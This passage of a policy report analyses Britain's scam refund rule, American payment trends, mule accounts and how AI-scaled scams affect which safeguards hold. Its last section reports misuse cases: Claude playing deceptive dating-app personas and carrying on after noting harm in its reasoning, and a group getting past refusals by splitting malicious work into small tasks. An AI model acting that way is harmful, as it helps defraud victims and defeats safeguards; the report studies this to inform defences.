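Displacement looks worse when measured by number of cases. Frontier estimates that there were about 34,800 fewer domestic scams a year, and 8,700 more involving payments abroad. Scams between two accounts at the same bank, which the rule also leaves out, rose from under 2,000 cases in 2023 to nearly 18,000 in 2025. Together, the two increases equal about 70% of the estimated fall. Most of the same-bank scams seem to be small, and it is unclear why their number rose. Scammers can use this gap only if they have a mule account at the victim's bank.

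Victims are worse off when fraud moves abroad, even if the total stays the same. Before the rule, providers refunded 54% of APP losses, so the £73 million fall in domestic fraud saved victims only about £34 million. If banks refund none of the extra £39 million lost abroad, victims lose slightly more from the move than they saved. They are still better off overall, because higher refund rates on domestic scams save them a further £39 million a year.

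On balance, scammers do not seem to have moved into unauthorised fraud. Losses to it were £709 million in 2023 and £703 million in 2025, as a rise in card fraud roughly cancelled out a fall in remote banking fraud. Several providers told Frontier that work on APP scams had taken staff and money away from preventing other fraud, especially at small firms. Many others said their new monitoring caught other kinds of fraud too.

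If fraud moves to payments the refund rule doesn't cover, that is a better reason to widen the rule than to abolish it. A British regulator cannot make a foreign bank pay half of a refund, but it could make the sending bank pay its own half. That would give banks a reason to check payments abroad more carefully, though scammers could then move again, perhaps to cash.

### How American victims pay

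In the United States, where no rule requires refunds for authorised fraud, scam payments have still shifted between payment methods. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City studied more than 14 million fraud reports from 2020 to 2024. They looked at the five types of scam with the largest losses: investment, romance, online shopping, business impersonation and government impersonation.

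Cash, cheques and money transfer services made up a falling share of reports in all five scam types. Gift cards declined sharply in both types of impersonation scam. Bank transfers, crypto and payment apps made up a growing share of reports in every type except online shopping.

Losses are usually larger with the newer payment methods. In 2024 the average reported loss was $44,000 by bank transfer and $30,000 in crypto, compared with $14,000 by cash or cheque and $3,000 by card. This is partly because investment scammers, who take the most money, favour transfers and crypto. According to the FTC, the American consumer protection agency, people lost more through bank transfers and crypto in 2024 than through all other methods combined. The pattern continued in 2025, when victims reported losing over $4 billion by those two methods and $736.9 million by credit card and payment app (AARP, 2026).

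Complaints to the FBI about crypto cash machines also rose in 2025, by 23% to more than 13,400, and losses rose by 58% to over $388 million (FBI, 2026). The average loss therefore rose by more than a quarter, to about $29,000. Like the 2024 total, these national figures cannot show whether state caps work.

Retailers' 2018 limits on gift cards may not be what drove scammers to crypto machines and bank transfers, because reported gift-card losses kept growing for years afterward. The Kansas City economists suggest instead that crypto machines became easier to find and payment apps more popular. Scammers may have changed methods because the new ones paid better, whether or not the old ones had become harder to use. This could also explain some of the growth in crypto scams in Britain.

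The American figures cannot show whether more scammers now send somebody to collect cash in person, because the Kansas City study groups cash with cheques, money orders and services such as Western Union. Doorstep collections could have risen while the group's total fell.

### Do refunds make customers careless?

The usual objection to compulsory refunds is that they will make customers careless. In the rule's first year, British providers refused about 3% of claims by value because the customer had not been cautious enough, and another 0.5% because they concluded the customer was lying about the scam.

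These low figures are only weak evidence that customers are careful. One firm refused 28% of claims by value for lack of caution, while most large firms refused less than 1% or none. Customers are unlikely to differ that much between firms, so the refusal rate mostly reflects how each firm interprets the rule. Some providers say the caution test is too hard to use, and one said it had never refused a claim on that ground because the threshold was "extremely high".

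Among the 12 firms that supplied reasons for refusal, the most common was that the customer had not answered the firm's requests for information. That happens after the scam, so it isn't evidence of how careful the customer was before paying. There is also no figure from before October 2024 for comparison.

Repeat claims are better evidence. Frontier found that a growing share of claims came from people who had claimed before, but the growth started before the rule and did not speed up afterwards. If refunds quickly made people careless, repeat claims should have jumped, because people who have had a refund are the most likely to rely on another. In the Payment Systems Regulator's survey, 53% of them were confident of getting their money back if they paid a fraudster again, compared with 30% of victims who had not had a refund and 25% of people who had never been victims. However, the repeat-claims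 data cover only one year and would miss anyone who claimed from two different banks.

The rule could not have made most people careless in that year, since only 24% had heard of it in January 2025. The effect could therefore appear later. Awareness will probably grow, since providers were refunding more than 20,000 victims a month by the summer of 2025. Some customers who don't know of any rule may also assume that their bank will sort things out. One provider complained that it is hard to make people alert to losing money when, in theory, they will not lose it.

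Providers expect carelessness to show up first in small purchases. One told Frontier that a customer has no incentive to check before buying expensive trainers from a stranger on Facebook Marketplace. Purchase and advance fee scams have grown since the rule began, though possibly for other reasons, such as cheaper fake adverts.

The optional excess weakens this argument. When a bank charges it, the buyer loses a large share of the refund on a small purchase, and so still has a good reason to check the seller. If refunds make people careless, purchase scams should have grown faster at banks that waive the excess than at banks that charge it. Banks differ in other ways, so the best test would follow a bank that changed its policy. Nobody seems to have published either comparison.

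A refund does not undo all the harm, either. In the same survey, only 15% of victims reported no long-term effects. About half trusted other people less, and 21% felt depressed or anxious. Interviewees told Frontier that shame and self-doubt often remain after the money comes back. Most people would therefore still want to avoid a romance or impersonation scam even with a certain refund. Being scammed over a pair of trainers is less upsetting, so the providers' concern about small purchases is more plausible than a general fear that refunds make customers careless.

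False claims are a separate problem because the customer has not been deceived. A survey of 18 providers suggests that suspected cases rose from about 1,500 a quarter before the rule to 2,600 after it, and their value from £2.4 million to £2.8 million. Medium and large firms that had not signed the earlier voluntary code accounted for the whole increase. One would expect a real rise at these firms, since they had rarely paid refunds before and there was little to gain from a false claim. But they may also have started looking harder for false claims once they had to pay refunds.

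One provider estimated that false claims had risen by 10% to 20%, and said that a first false claim would probably succeed because firms have little time to investigate. Consumer groups reply that firms can pause the five-day limit when they are suspicious. Even if every suspected claim were false, the total of £2.8 million a quarter would be small compared with refunds of about £60 million a quarter. The real total could be higher, because firms cannot count false claims they don't detect.

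An experiment could settle more of this than refusal rates can, but no published one seems to have varied whether people expect a refund and then measured how careful they were. *Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) comes closest. It gave British adults three payment tasks in a mock banking app, one of which was a scam, and rewarded them for making the honest payments and avoiding the fraudulent one. It varied the app's warnings and buttons but did not vary the refund.

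Warnings about the possible loss reduced the share of people who fell for the scam by 18%, and the effect faded with repetition. Clear buttons to cancel or postpone the payment, together with warnings only on risky payments, reduced that share by 81%. So app design can change people's behaviour a great deal, at least when little is at stake and no scammer is talking to them.

The same set-up could be used to test moral hazard. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants that the bank would refund any loss, less an excess, and see how many more of them paid the scammer than in the other half. Varying the excess between £0 and £100 would show whether the excess keeps people careful.

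### What the controls cost

Frontier Economics estimates that providers spend an extra £44 million to £56 million a year. About three-quarters goes to detecting and preventing fraud, and the rest to handling claims, settling disputes and reporting. The figure excludes refunds, which move losses from victims to providers. The total refund bill did not change because higher refund rates cancelled out the savings from less fraud.

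The estimate is approximate. It comes from 17 firms that account for three-quarters of Faster Payments volume, and many of them would have spent some of the money anyway. Where a firm could not say how much of its spending the policies had caused, Frontier assumed 50% for its low estimate and 80% for its high one.

The table starts with the £73 million fall in fraud, subtracts providers' costs, and then adds the less certain items one at a time. Frontier did not measure what delays and extra checks cost consumers, so the last row uses the regulator's forecast from before the rule, which was £6 million to £25 million a year.

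| What the calculation includes | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|
| Measured fall in fraud, less providers' costs | £17m to £29m |
| Also assuming that slowly reported scams fell as much as the others (£18m) | £35m to £47m |
| Also blaming the rule for the whole rise in scams abroad (£39m) | −£4m to £8m |
| Also subtracting the forecast cost of delays and checks | −£29m to £2m |

The last row uses a pessimistic estimate of displacement. It also leaves out the distress people avoid when there are fewer scams, and it assumes that fraud would have stayed at its 2023 level without the rule. If fraud would instead have grown by roughly 8%, even the worst figure in the table would rise to about zero.

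However, every row counts the whole fall in fraud as an effect of the rule. If the rule caused only half of the £73 million, the first row would show a loss of about £8 million to £20 million. Savings and costs are therefore so close that the case for the rule depends heavily on who should bear the loss. Victims gain about £73 million a year from higher refunds and fewer unrefunded losses, before counting any increase abroad, and providers pay the £44 million to £56 million.

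### Delayed payments and frozen accounts

Honest customers also face delays, questions and blocked payments. The extent is unknown because providers did not give Frontier comparable figures for held payments or false alarms. One firm said it had "frozen more payments than we've ever frozen before". Firms say they focus on risky payments, such as those sent abroad or to crypto exchanges. Mistakes may hurt business customers most, since a held payment can delay staff wages.

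"Pay by bank" buttons in online shops have also become harder to use. One firm, which has an interest in fewer checks, described payments that took customers through between six and 16 screens. It also said that after one bank began requiring a card reader for a customer's first such payment to a shop, the share of customers who completed the payment fell by around ten percentage points. The number of Faster Payments grew by 12% in the rule's first year, and the ombudsman received relatively few complaints about delays, so the extra checks have not driven people away from bank transfers in general.

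A frozen account does more damage than a held payment, because the owner may be unable to pay rent or buy food. Receiving banks now have a stronger reason to freeze accounts that look like mule accounts, and some of those accounts belong to honest people. A consumer organisation described a freeze that was especially hard on a victim who could hardly leave home and relied on online banking. Frontier considers the risk of banks closing honest customers' accounts limited, but it relies mainly on what the banks say.

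The refund rule gives banks a reason to stop too many payments. Suppose that investigating a held payment costs a bank £5, and that missing the £4,000 scam costs it £1,950. The bank could hold up to 390 payments to catch that scam without losing money. If the 389 honest customers would each pay £10 to avoid the wait, the holds would cost them £3,890, almost as much as the scam. The bank does not bear that cost, so it would still hold the payments unless it feared that annoyed customers would leave. The regulator could reduce this problem by making banks publish how many honest payments they hold and for how long.

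### Small providers

The cost of refunds fell at about half of the firms in Frontier's sample and rose at the other half. The largest fall was £14 million a year and the largest rise £18 million. Most firms had a saving or an increase of less than 0.5% of revenue, but three had increases of more than 1%, including one of 2.6%. Frontier calculates that a 2.6% loss of revenue would cut a typical bank's return on equity from 12.5% to 11.7%. A large bank could probably absorb that loss, but a young firm that is not yet profitable may not be able to.

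Tred, a small British financial technology firm, left the payments market at the start of 2025 and blamed the refund rule. There is no sign of a wave of such exits, and the number of payment firms entering insolvency has been stable. But that number leaves out firms that never start because the liability looks too large, so the effect on competition may take years to show.

Customers probably also pay part of the cost. Several large providers told Frontier that they absorb the costs in their prices or spread them across all customers.

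Leaving people to protect themselves may also hurt honest new businesses. Which?'s *The ripples of fraud* suggests that some shoppers who meet more fraud online become warier of unfamiliar businesses, which makes it harder for new sellers to compete. If payment rules make those shoppers more confident, honest new sellers would benefit too, but Frontier could not put a value on this benefit.

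## Which safeguards hold when scam attempts multiply?

The British evidence describes fraud at roughly today's volume. A safeguard that is worth its cost now could still fail if criminals use software to make ten times as many attempts, and at three cents for a tailored email they could afford to. A simple formula helps to show which safeguards would hold:

money taken = attempts × share of targets who agree to pay × share of payments that get past the controls × average payment

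Suppose, using invented numbers, that criminals make 1,000,000 attempts, 0.1% of the targets agree to pay £1,000 each, and nothing blocks the payments. The criminals take £1 million. Training that cut the share who agree by a fifth would reduce this to £0.8 million, although ordinary training achieved less than that in the workplace trials. A control that blocked 80% of the payments would reduce it to £0.2 million.

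With ten times as many attempts, the criminals take £8 million despite the training and £2 million despite the control. The control is much better at either volume, but growth in attempts can offset both. Losses return to their original level once attempts rise by 25% with the training, or to five times their original number with the control. If attempts grew by 62% a year, the rise that BioCatch counted at nine British institutions in 2025, that would take less than six months with the training and a little over three years with the control.

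A ceiling, by contrast, limits the total loss. If criminals have 200 mule accounts and banks freeze each one once it has received £2,000, the criminals can take at most £0.4 million, whether they make one million attempts or ten million. Losses are higher under this ceiling than under the 80% control until attempts pass two million, and lower after that.

Many payment controls, including some called caps, reduce losses only by a percentage. A limit of £1,000 a day on transfers to new payees reduces what each victim loses, but ten times as many victims would still lose ten times as much in total. Controls that rely on staff may stop a smaller percentage as attempts increase. A team that phones customers and can stop 800 payments a year would stop 80% of 1,000 scam payments but only 8% of 10,000.

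Making banks liable for scam losses can become a stronger safeguard as those losses rise. Suppose that banks refund every victim and that an automatic control blocking 80% of scam payments costs them £1 million a year. At one million attempts a year, the control would save them £0.8 million, so they do not buy it. At ten million, it would save £8 million, so they do. After that, losses grow in proportion to attempts again until another control becomes worth buying.

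| Safeguard (invented figures) | Taken at 1 million attempts | Taken at 10 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | £1m | £10m |
| Training that cuts persuasion by a fifth | £0.8m | £8m |
| Automatic control that blocks 80% of payments | £0.2m | £2m |
| Staff who can stop 800 payments | £0.2m | £9.2m |
| 200 mule accounts, frozen at £2,000 each | £0.4m | £0.4m |
| Full refund liability, with the automatic control on sale for £1m | £1m | £2m |

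To hold up as scam attempts multiply, a safeguard has to limit something that criminals need and cannot easily get more of, or become stronger as losses rise. Being part of the payment system is not enough, because name checks are part of it and losses would still grow with attempts.

### Mule accounts as the bottleneck

The argument about scarce resources comes partly from research on stolen bank passwords. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, started from the American rule that banks must refund unauthorised transfers. Banks can afford this only if they can usually reverse them, so a thief with a stolen password can move money but has trouble keeping it. He needs a mule to receive the money and forward it by an irreversible method.

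In one example, a thief sends $9,000 from the victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and wires the other $8,100 to the thief. When the bank reverses the first transfer, the mule has to return the full $9,000 and so loses $8,100, the same amount the thief gained.

Stolen bank logins were more plentiful than the money mules needed to move the funds. One network of infected computers collected 8,310 logins in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Most mules handled a single transfer, according to a journalist who had interviewed more than 150 of them, so using all the logins from this network alone would have taken around 300,000 mules a year. Cisco, a network equipment company, estimated that there could be 10,000 stolen logins for every available mule. Sellers offered logins for at most about 5% of the account balance, which is consistent with a surplus, though researchers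 had seen only the offers, not completed sales.

Florêncio and Herley compared the situation to a large lake of passwords drained by a "narrow pipe of mules". Shrinking the lake might not reduce the harm. Similarly, once the 200 accounts in the invented example are full, training that cut the number of willing payers from 1,000 to 800 would not reduce the number who lose money, because the criminals could collect from only 400 of them anyway.

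Their argument covers unauthorised fraud against American consumers, and they did not claim it applied elsewhere. In a British authorised push payment (APP) scam, the victim's transfer is already final, so the mule account mainly hides who receives the money. But the scammer still needs an account that cannot be traced to him, and it is useless once a bank freezes it.

The ceiling also depends on when banks freeze accounts. If a bank acts after two victims complain, regardless of how much they sent, a scammer with many willing victims can use his accounts only for the richest. Florêncio and Herley expected thieves to choose among stolen passwords in the same way. With 200 accounts and two payments of £3,000 into each, the scammer would take £1.2 million instead of £0.4 million. A limit on how much a new or suspicious account can receive would therefore be a more reliable ceiling than a freeze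 triggered by complaints.

### When card networks cut off spammers

Sellers of counterfeit software and unlicensed medicines once depended on a similar bottleneck. In 2011, a research group found that three banks handled card payments for the goods in more than 95% of the spam emails it studied, and *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), from the same group, built on that finding. A seller could replace a blocked web address within minutes for a few dollars, but if he lost his merchant account, which lets a business take card payments, he could lose weeks of sales and hundreds of thousands of dollars that the bank had held back to cover refunds.

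In late 2011, brand owners began to attack these accounts systematically. They placed test orders to find out which bank took the payment, then complained to the card network, which could fine the bank. McCoy's team followed 40 sales programmes for two years by placing test orders too. When an account closed after a complaint, the seller had moved to a different bank by the next order in 69% of cases, compared with about 45% without a complaint. All later orders failed in 21% of cases after a complaint and 18% otherwise, so a single complaint usually forced the seller to change banks but rarely ended the business.

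Sustained complaints were more effective. Owners of counterfeited software brands pursued every programme and each new account it opened. In six of the 16 cases, no order succeeded after a complaint, and one forum user wrote that all the programmes had closed. Complaints against online pharmacies were less comprehensive, and most of the pharmacies survived.

The pharmacies adapted by trying to keep investigators out. Some demanded a photo ID or prescription from new customers, which also drove away real buyers. One advertiser said only about 10% of his orders were going through. By 2016, according to McCoy (2016), payment processors working for counterfeiters shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

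The case supports the scarce-resource argument, since sending more spam could not help a seller who had no way to take payment. But a merchant account is harder to replace than a mule account, because the seller needed a bank that would keep a risky business as a customer for months. The caller in the £4,000 case needs somebody's personal account for one afternoon.

Mule activity is still somewhat concentrated in certain firms. Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK money mule surge highlights fraud as national security threat* reports that a fifth of the money in the Lloyds mule data went through one digital finance firm. Tighter checks at that firm could help a great deal for a while, though its mules could move elsewhere.

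### What cheap conversation changes

Scammers' time used to be scarce too. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, asked why scammers, who lie about so much else, say they are from a country that many people associate with scams. In one online collection of scam emails, 51% named Nigeria and another 34% named a different West African country.

His answer was that sending the email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long exchange that takes up the scammer's time, which is wasted if the person later backs out. An absurd story puts such people off at the start and leaves mostly those who are likely to pay.

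Herley expressed this as a condition. Pursuing everyone is profitable only if

d > C / (G + C)

where *d* is the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* is the net gain from one who does and *C* is the cost of pursuing one who does not. Suppose that a scammer gains £1,000 from each success and spends £20 of labour on each failure. He needs more than one success in every 51 conversations. If software cuts the cost of a failure to 20p, he needs only one in about 5,000.

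A scammer with such software no longer needs an absurd story. He can send a believable message, reply to everyone who answers, and keep talking to the hesitant people whom workers in scam compounds now drop. Serious attempts could then multiply even if the number of first messages stayed the same. Herley's model used no data on scammers' costs, but the compound insiders described scammers sorting targets in much the same way.

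The number of victims may not rise in proportion to attempts, as the formula assumes it does. Florêncio and Herley argued that thieves share a limited pool of victims, and that a steady stream of phishing may alert even unsophisticated users. If the same 1,000 people in a million are the only ones who would ever pay, nine more attempts on everyone would find few new victims. In the hospital trial, however, repeated test emails kept catching staff who had not clicked before. Clicking is much easier than paying, so the number of people who pay probably rises with more attempts, but less than proportionally.

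Herley also suggested adding fake victims to waste scammers' time. In one of his examples, a tenfold fall in the share of genuine prospects cut the number of victims found a thousandfold, because the scammer had to become much more selective. Automation weakens this defence because software can talk to a decoy for an hour at almost no cost. Decoys could still work at the final stage, which Gressel and colleagues expect human scammers to keep handling.

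Decoys can also uncover mule accounts by asking where to send the money. Several providers told Frontier Economics that they were using more outside help to find mule networks, including information from people who pose as victims. Decoys could be one of the few safeguards that improve with volume, because ten times as many random calls would reach decoys ten times as often. Nobody seems to have published how many mule accounts decoys find before a real victim pays into them.

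### Is the supply of accounts still limited?

Britain's supply of mule accounts is large. Thirty-five firms removed 222,173 customers as money mules, 4.4% more than the year before, according to FCA figures reported by Financial Planning Today. That is nearly as many as there were APP fraud cases in 2025, and APP losses come to about £2,600 per mule. The comparison is rough, because mules also move money from other crimes and banks miss some mules. But it suggests that criminals use up accounts quickly and can replace them on a large scale.

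Replacing ten times as many mules would be harder, because criminals would need more than two million a year, or about one British adult in 25 if each were a different person. The supply of real people's accounts therefore probably limits fraud, though the limit is high. Criminals could raise it by recruiting more efficiently or using invented identities, and AI may help with both.

Recruiting a mule is often a scam in itself. *Fraudscape 2026* (2026), from the British fraud prevention service Cifas, lists fake jobs, "business opportunities" and deliberate overpayments to people selling things online as common lures. If software can win a victim's trust for a few pence, it can win a future mule's trust too. In the invented example, ten times as many mule accounts would raise the ceiling from £0.4 million to £4 million, and the ceiling would grow with attempts, as the losses left after a percentage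 cut do.

Cifas' *Nearly three in five (59%) fraud-risk cases linked to identity fraud* (2026) reports more than 13,000 money mule cases in the first half of 2026, 69% more than a year earlier. People under 30 accounted for 57% of them. Muncaster's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* (2026) attributes some of the rise to better detection and to a new label for mule cases that Cifas members began using in 2025.

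The increase may have stopped. The 69% rise implies about 7,700 cases in the first half of 2025. Cifas counted just over 22,000 for the whole year, which leaves about 14,300 for the second half. If the two releases count the same thing, the total of about 13,000 cases in early 2026 did not exceed the total for the previous six months. None of these figures measures how many recruiters used AI.

The evidence on false identities is similarly mixed. Cifas recorded more than 63,000 cases of identity fraud involving bank accounts in 2025, up 10%, and Biometric Update reports a 455% rise for personal instant and easy-access accounts. In the first half of 2026, cases involving bank accounts fell 7% from a year earlier, to 23,382, according to Payment Expert (2026). Muncaster reports that filings in the narrower "false identity" category fell 35%, mainly in banking and telecoms.

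Fewer filings could mean fewer false accounts or better forgeries. Cifas is increasingly worried about AI-made documents and synthetic identities, which typically mix real and invented details. A living person may notice and complain when a criminal opens an account in their name, but nobody complains about an account in an invented person's name, so banks may discover it only after it has received stolen money, if at all.

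The price of a mule account would be a better measure than the number of filings. Florêncio and Herley inferred from the low price of passwords that passwords were not the scarce part of the business. If AI were making mule accounts easier to get, recruiters should be offering smaller commissions and sellers should be asking less for ready-made accounts. Researchers could track these offers monthly on the social media channels where recruiters advertise, though offers are weaker evidence than completed sales.

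Crypto scams avoid the shortage of mule accounts. *MPOCryptoML* (2025), a paper on detecting crypto laundering, describes stolen funds passing quickly through intermediary addresses that send out nearly as much as they receive. These addresses serve the same purpose as mule accounts, but anyone can create one for free without identity documents. The remaining bottleneck is where the victim's pounds are converted to cryptocurrency, often through her own account at an exchange. A cap there would limit what each victim loses, but total losses would still grow with the number of victims. A limit on bank accounts would therefore restrict only scams that need them, and some fraud has probably already moved to other routes.

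### Does liability tighten the ceiling?

The British refund rule was meant to make firms look harder for mules as losses grow, and some did. The firm whose chief executive had ordered a review of its fraud controls told Frontier that it invested because refunds could have raised its annual losses from a relatively small amount to "15, 20 million". A large bank that had signed the earlier voluntary code found that the equal split of refunds strengthened the case for detecting mules, and it introduced a new system to monitor incoming payments.

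These are firms' own accounts, but they fit the invented example, in which a bank buys a control when the expected refunds exceed the control's cost. They cover only the first year or so of the rule, when firms were catching up on controls that already existed. It is unclear whether firms could keep buying better controls if attempts grew tenfold.

Providers recover little of the stolen money, which shows that the ceiling on criminals' takings is still high. Under the refund rule, receiving providers returned some or all of the money in 28% of claims. Small firms got back only 5% to 6% of the value their customers had sent to scammers, compared with 19% for the large signatories, perhaps because the small firms were slower to raise the alarm. Freezing accounts sooner would lower the ceiling even if banks found no more mules. If banks in the invented example froze each account after £1,000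 instead of £2,000, the criminals could take only £0.2 million.

Liability does less to stop a mule from opening an account at another firm. One small provider told Frontier that it blocks suspected fraudsters, who then open accounts elsewhere in an "endless" process. British firms ended 453,230 customer relationships over suspected financial crime in 2024/25, up from 45,091 in 2016/17, according to the FCA's *Information on annual financial crime data return* (2026). If many of those customers opened accounts elsewhere, the closures did little to reduce the supply of mule accounts.

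Firms could prevent this by sharing what they know, but the refund rule gives them little reason to, because a firm that warns a competitor about a mule saves the competitor money. Providers told Frontier that sharing data is worthwhile only once most firms take part, and that efforts to make it compulsory have stalled. Firms can already share cases through the Cifas database, but the 22,000 mule cases it recorded in 2025 were only about a tenth of the FCA's count of removed customers. Firms may have filed other cases under different labels.

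India shares such information on a larger scale. *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem* (2026) reports that a government registry has given participating institutions details of more than two million first-layer mule accounts, which receive money directly from victims. It is unclear how much fraud this has prevented.

Sharing reports of money mules can also harm people who did not know they were moving stolen money. Cifas filings on mules fell by 17% in the first half of 2025, and analysts quoted by Payments Industry Intelligence attributed the drop to guidance that encouraged firms to treat vulnerable customers more carefully. A 19-year-old whom a fake employer tricked into forwarding money may deserve that care. But if her bank closes the account without telling anyone, the same employer can ask her to open another.

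## Where AI misuse policy should act: models, platforms or payments

A limit on mule accounts takes effect only after a scammer has found a victim and persuaded them to pay. Many banks and some regulators would rather stop the scam earlier, on the platforms and phone networks that carry it or at the AI models that help write it.

### The case for stopping scams early

A bank has to judge each payment separately, but a platform that removes one fake investment advert protects everybody who would have seen it, however they would have paid. This prevents losses through foreign transfers, crypto and gold bars, which the British refund rule leaves out. It also spares people the distress that a refund cannot undo, and no honest payer has to wait while a bank investigates.

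In Britain, UK Finance leads the campaign for this approach. It wants Parliament to make online marketplaces verify sellers and offer secure payment, and it wants Ofcom, the communications regulator, to give the largest platforms tougher duties to prevent fraud. Ofcom enforces the Online Safety Act, which became law in 2023. The act requires platforms to get better at detecting and removing harmful content, according to Which?'s *Fraud losses hit £1.17bn for second year running*. Three years after it became law, UK Finance was still urging Ofcom to "move swiftly" through a consultation on the tougher duties. The Payment Systems Regulator has also called for a "step-change" from technology and telecoms firms.

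The demand for seller checks is sensible because purchase scams make up most APP cases. Secure payment alone would achieve less, because scammers already persuade buyers to pay by bank transfer instead. A seller who has had to prove his identity takes a bigger risk when he suggests a bank transfer, although he could rent someone else's verified account, much as he rents a mule's bank account.

UK Finance's main evidence, that two-thirds of APP cases start online, has become harder to interpret. In 2025 banks could not establish the origin of scams that accounted for 24% of losses, up from 4% in 2022. Over those years, the online share of cases fell from 78% to 66%, and the share of losses that began with a call or text fell from 45% to 28%. Better defences may explain some of these falls, but the share of unknown origin grew by about as much as the other two shrank.

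Some evidence suggests that platforms could do more. When UK Finance and a major platform tested whether shared intelligence would improve the screening of adverts, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent ones. How much this hinders scammers depends on the share of fake adverts the platform was already catching. If it had been catching 50 in every 100, it would now catch 65, and scammers would have to submit about 43% more adverts to get as many through. If it had been catching only ten, it would now catch 13, and they would have to submit about 3% more.

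### What AI developers do about scams

The large AI developers forbid customers to use their models for fraud, train the models to refuse openly criminal requests, and close the accounts of people who break the rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish reports on the operations they find. These reports are among the few public records of how scammers use commercial AI.

OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks that probably worked from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria. They mostly used ChatGPT to translate, write messages and fill social media accounts. One network sent bulk texts to American phone numbers, inviting people into WhatsApp groups about investing. The scammers wrote the conversations that people saw there, in which half a dozen supposed members chatted about their investments, and translated each one from Chinese in a single block.

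In *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that it had banned another network, probably based around Poipet in Cambodia, after a lead from WhatsApp. According to the report, the network ran investment, romance, gambling and fake-police scams at the same time, and used ChatGPT to forge passports, legal notices and trading screens. The scammers' messages suggest that they contacted hundreds of people and that some lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify the losses.

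OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them. This is encouraging for vigilance, because a chatbot can check a message in seconds and isn't affected by the panic a customer may feel. But the estimate can include only the scam use that OpenAI recognises, and one scammer's session may reach hundreds of people, whereas a customer who checks a message protects only herself.

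Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the largest case so far. A Chinese app studio used Anthropic's Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of up to 94 each. About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, whom the studio paid to handle video calls and other tasks that might have exposed the software. Users paid for messages and matches with in-app coins.

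AI developers can sometimes detect an operation before it reaches its first victim. WDBO, a Florida radio station, quotes Anthropic as saying of political influence campaigns that "we may see it on Claude while the operation is still being built." Anthropic had the same opportunity with the dating apps, which the studio wrote with Claude, but the personas were already talking to 25,000 people by the time Anthropic found the network.

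### The limits of acting at the model

Refusals work poorly against scams because most of the work looks innocent. Content filters missed the simulated romance scams described earlier, and the dating-app personas were just as hard to spot. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app, and Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few of them, Claude noted the harm in its written reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but carried on.

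Criminals can also split a suspicious job into parts that look innocent. Anthropic describes an Iranian group that built fake login pages and malware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but it refused less consistently when the group broke the work into small web-development tasks across several sessions.

Each developer may see only part of an operation. The dating-app studio used Claude for conversation, another company's model to suggest replies for the paid workers, and an image model for the profile pictures. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) similarly observes that threat activity is not always limited to one AI model. OpenAI and Anthropic share what they find with other firms, which helps, but they do so voluntarily.

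Account bans don't stop operators for long either. OpenAI says that large scam centres very often try to restart after a ban, with small changes to avoid detection. Anthropic closed the accounts of a platform that resold AI access to virologists, but the operator was back within days. The dating-app studio bought its access through resellers who rotate accounts, so losing any one account did little to disrupt it.

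Criminals who run a model on their own computers avoid the controls that AI companies apply to their hosted services. The small models in the German phishing trial ran privately on one graphics card, and today's downloadable models are much better. According to *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024), nobody can reliably stop people from modifying a model for harmful purposes once its developer has released the weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic faced a similar problem in Mali, where a consultant used Claude to engineer a state surveillance system that ran on local models. Anthropic banned him, but the system kept working.

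These are good reasons to expect little from refusals, but weaker reasons to give up on investigating accounts. Anthropic found the dating apps even though no single conversation exposed them, and OpenAI found the Poipet network through a tip from another company. Such investigations suit large, long-running operations that need the best models, but do little against someone who needs a few hundred convincing emails.

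A developer's controls could cap fraud only if criminals could not get a good enough model elsewhere. Since they can, bans mostly raise their costs, while the mule accounts that receive victims' money are harder to replace.

### Defences outside the model

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025) that the main defences against misuse must lie outside the model, because whether a capability is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. For example, a phisher may ask a model to summarise someone's public profile and then to write a persuasive email. Neither request is malicious in itself, and the harmful plan exists only in the phisher's own software, which connects the two steps. A model strict enough to refuse these requests would also refuse legitimate ones, such as those from marketing departments.

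They don't oppose training models to refuse, which they think slows down casual criminals. But they would rely mainly on defences that already work against human attackers, and strengthen them with AI. For phishing, they list email filters, browser protections, operating system security features and user training.

Payment controls are missing from that list, although they fit the argument better than training does, since ordinary training changed clicking very little in the workplace trials. A bank that holds a £4,000 transfer to a suspicious account does not need to know whether a person or a machine made the phone call. *AI Goes Phishing*, a summary from BIFOLD, the Berlin institute whose researchers ran the German phishing trial, recommends a similar approach to office security. It calls for stricter containment on the assumption that tailored emails will eventually compromise some accounts.

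*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from advanced AI while treating its capabilities and spread as fixed, and resilience as the capacity to adapt. The British refund rule is an example of adaptation, although regulators did not design it with AI in mind. The regulator's ability to collect data from 23 providers, find the gaps and revise the rule is closer to resilience.

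*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) shows how the two kinds of defence work together. A developer's safeguards make it harder for a criminal to get help from the model, while measures elsewhere in society reduce his chance of success or the harm from each success. In the £4,000 case, a hold on the payment would reduce his chance of success, and a cap on payments to new payees would reduce the harm. A refund does neither directly, but it encourages banks to adopt measures that do.

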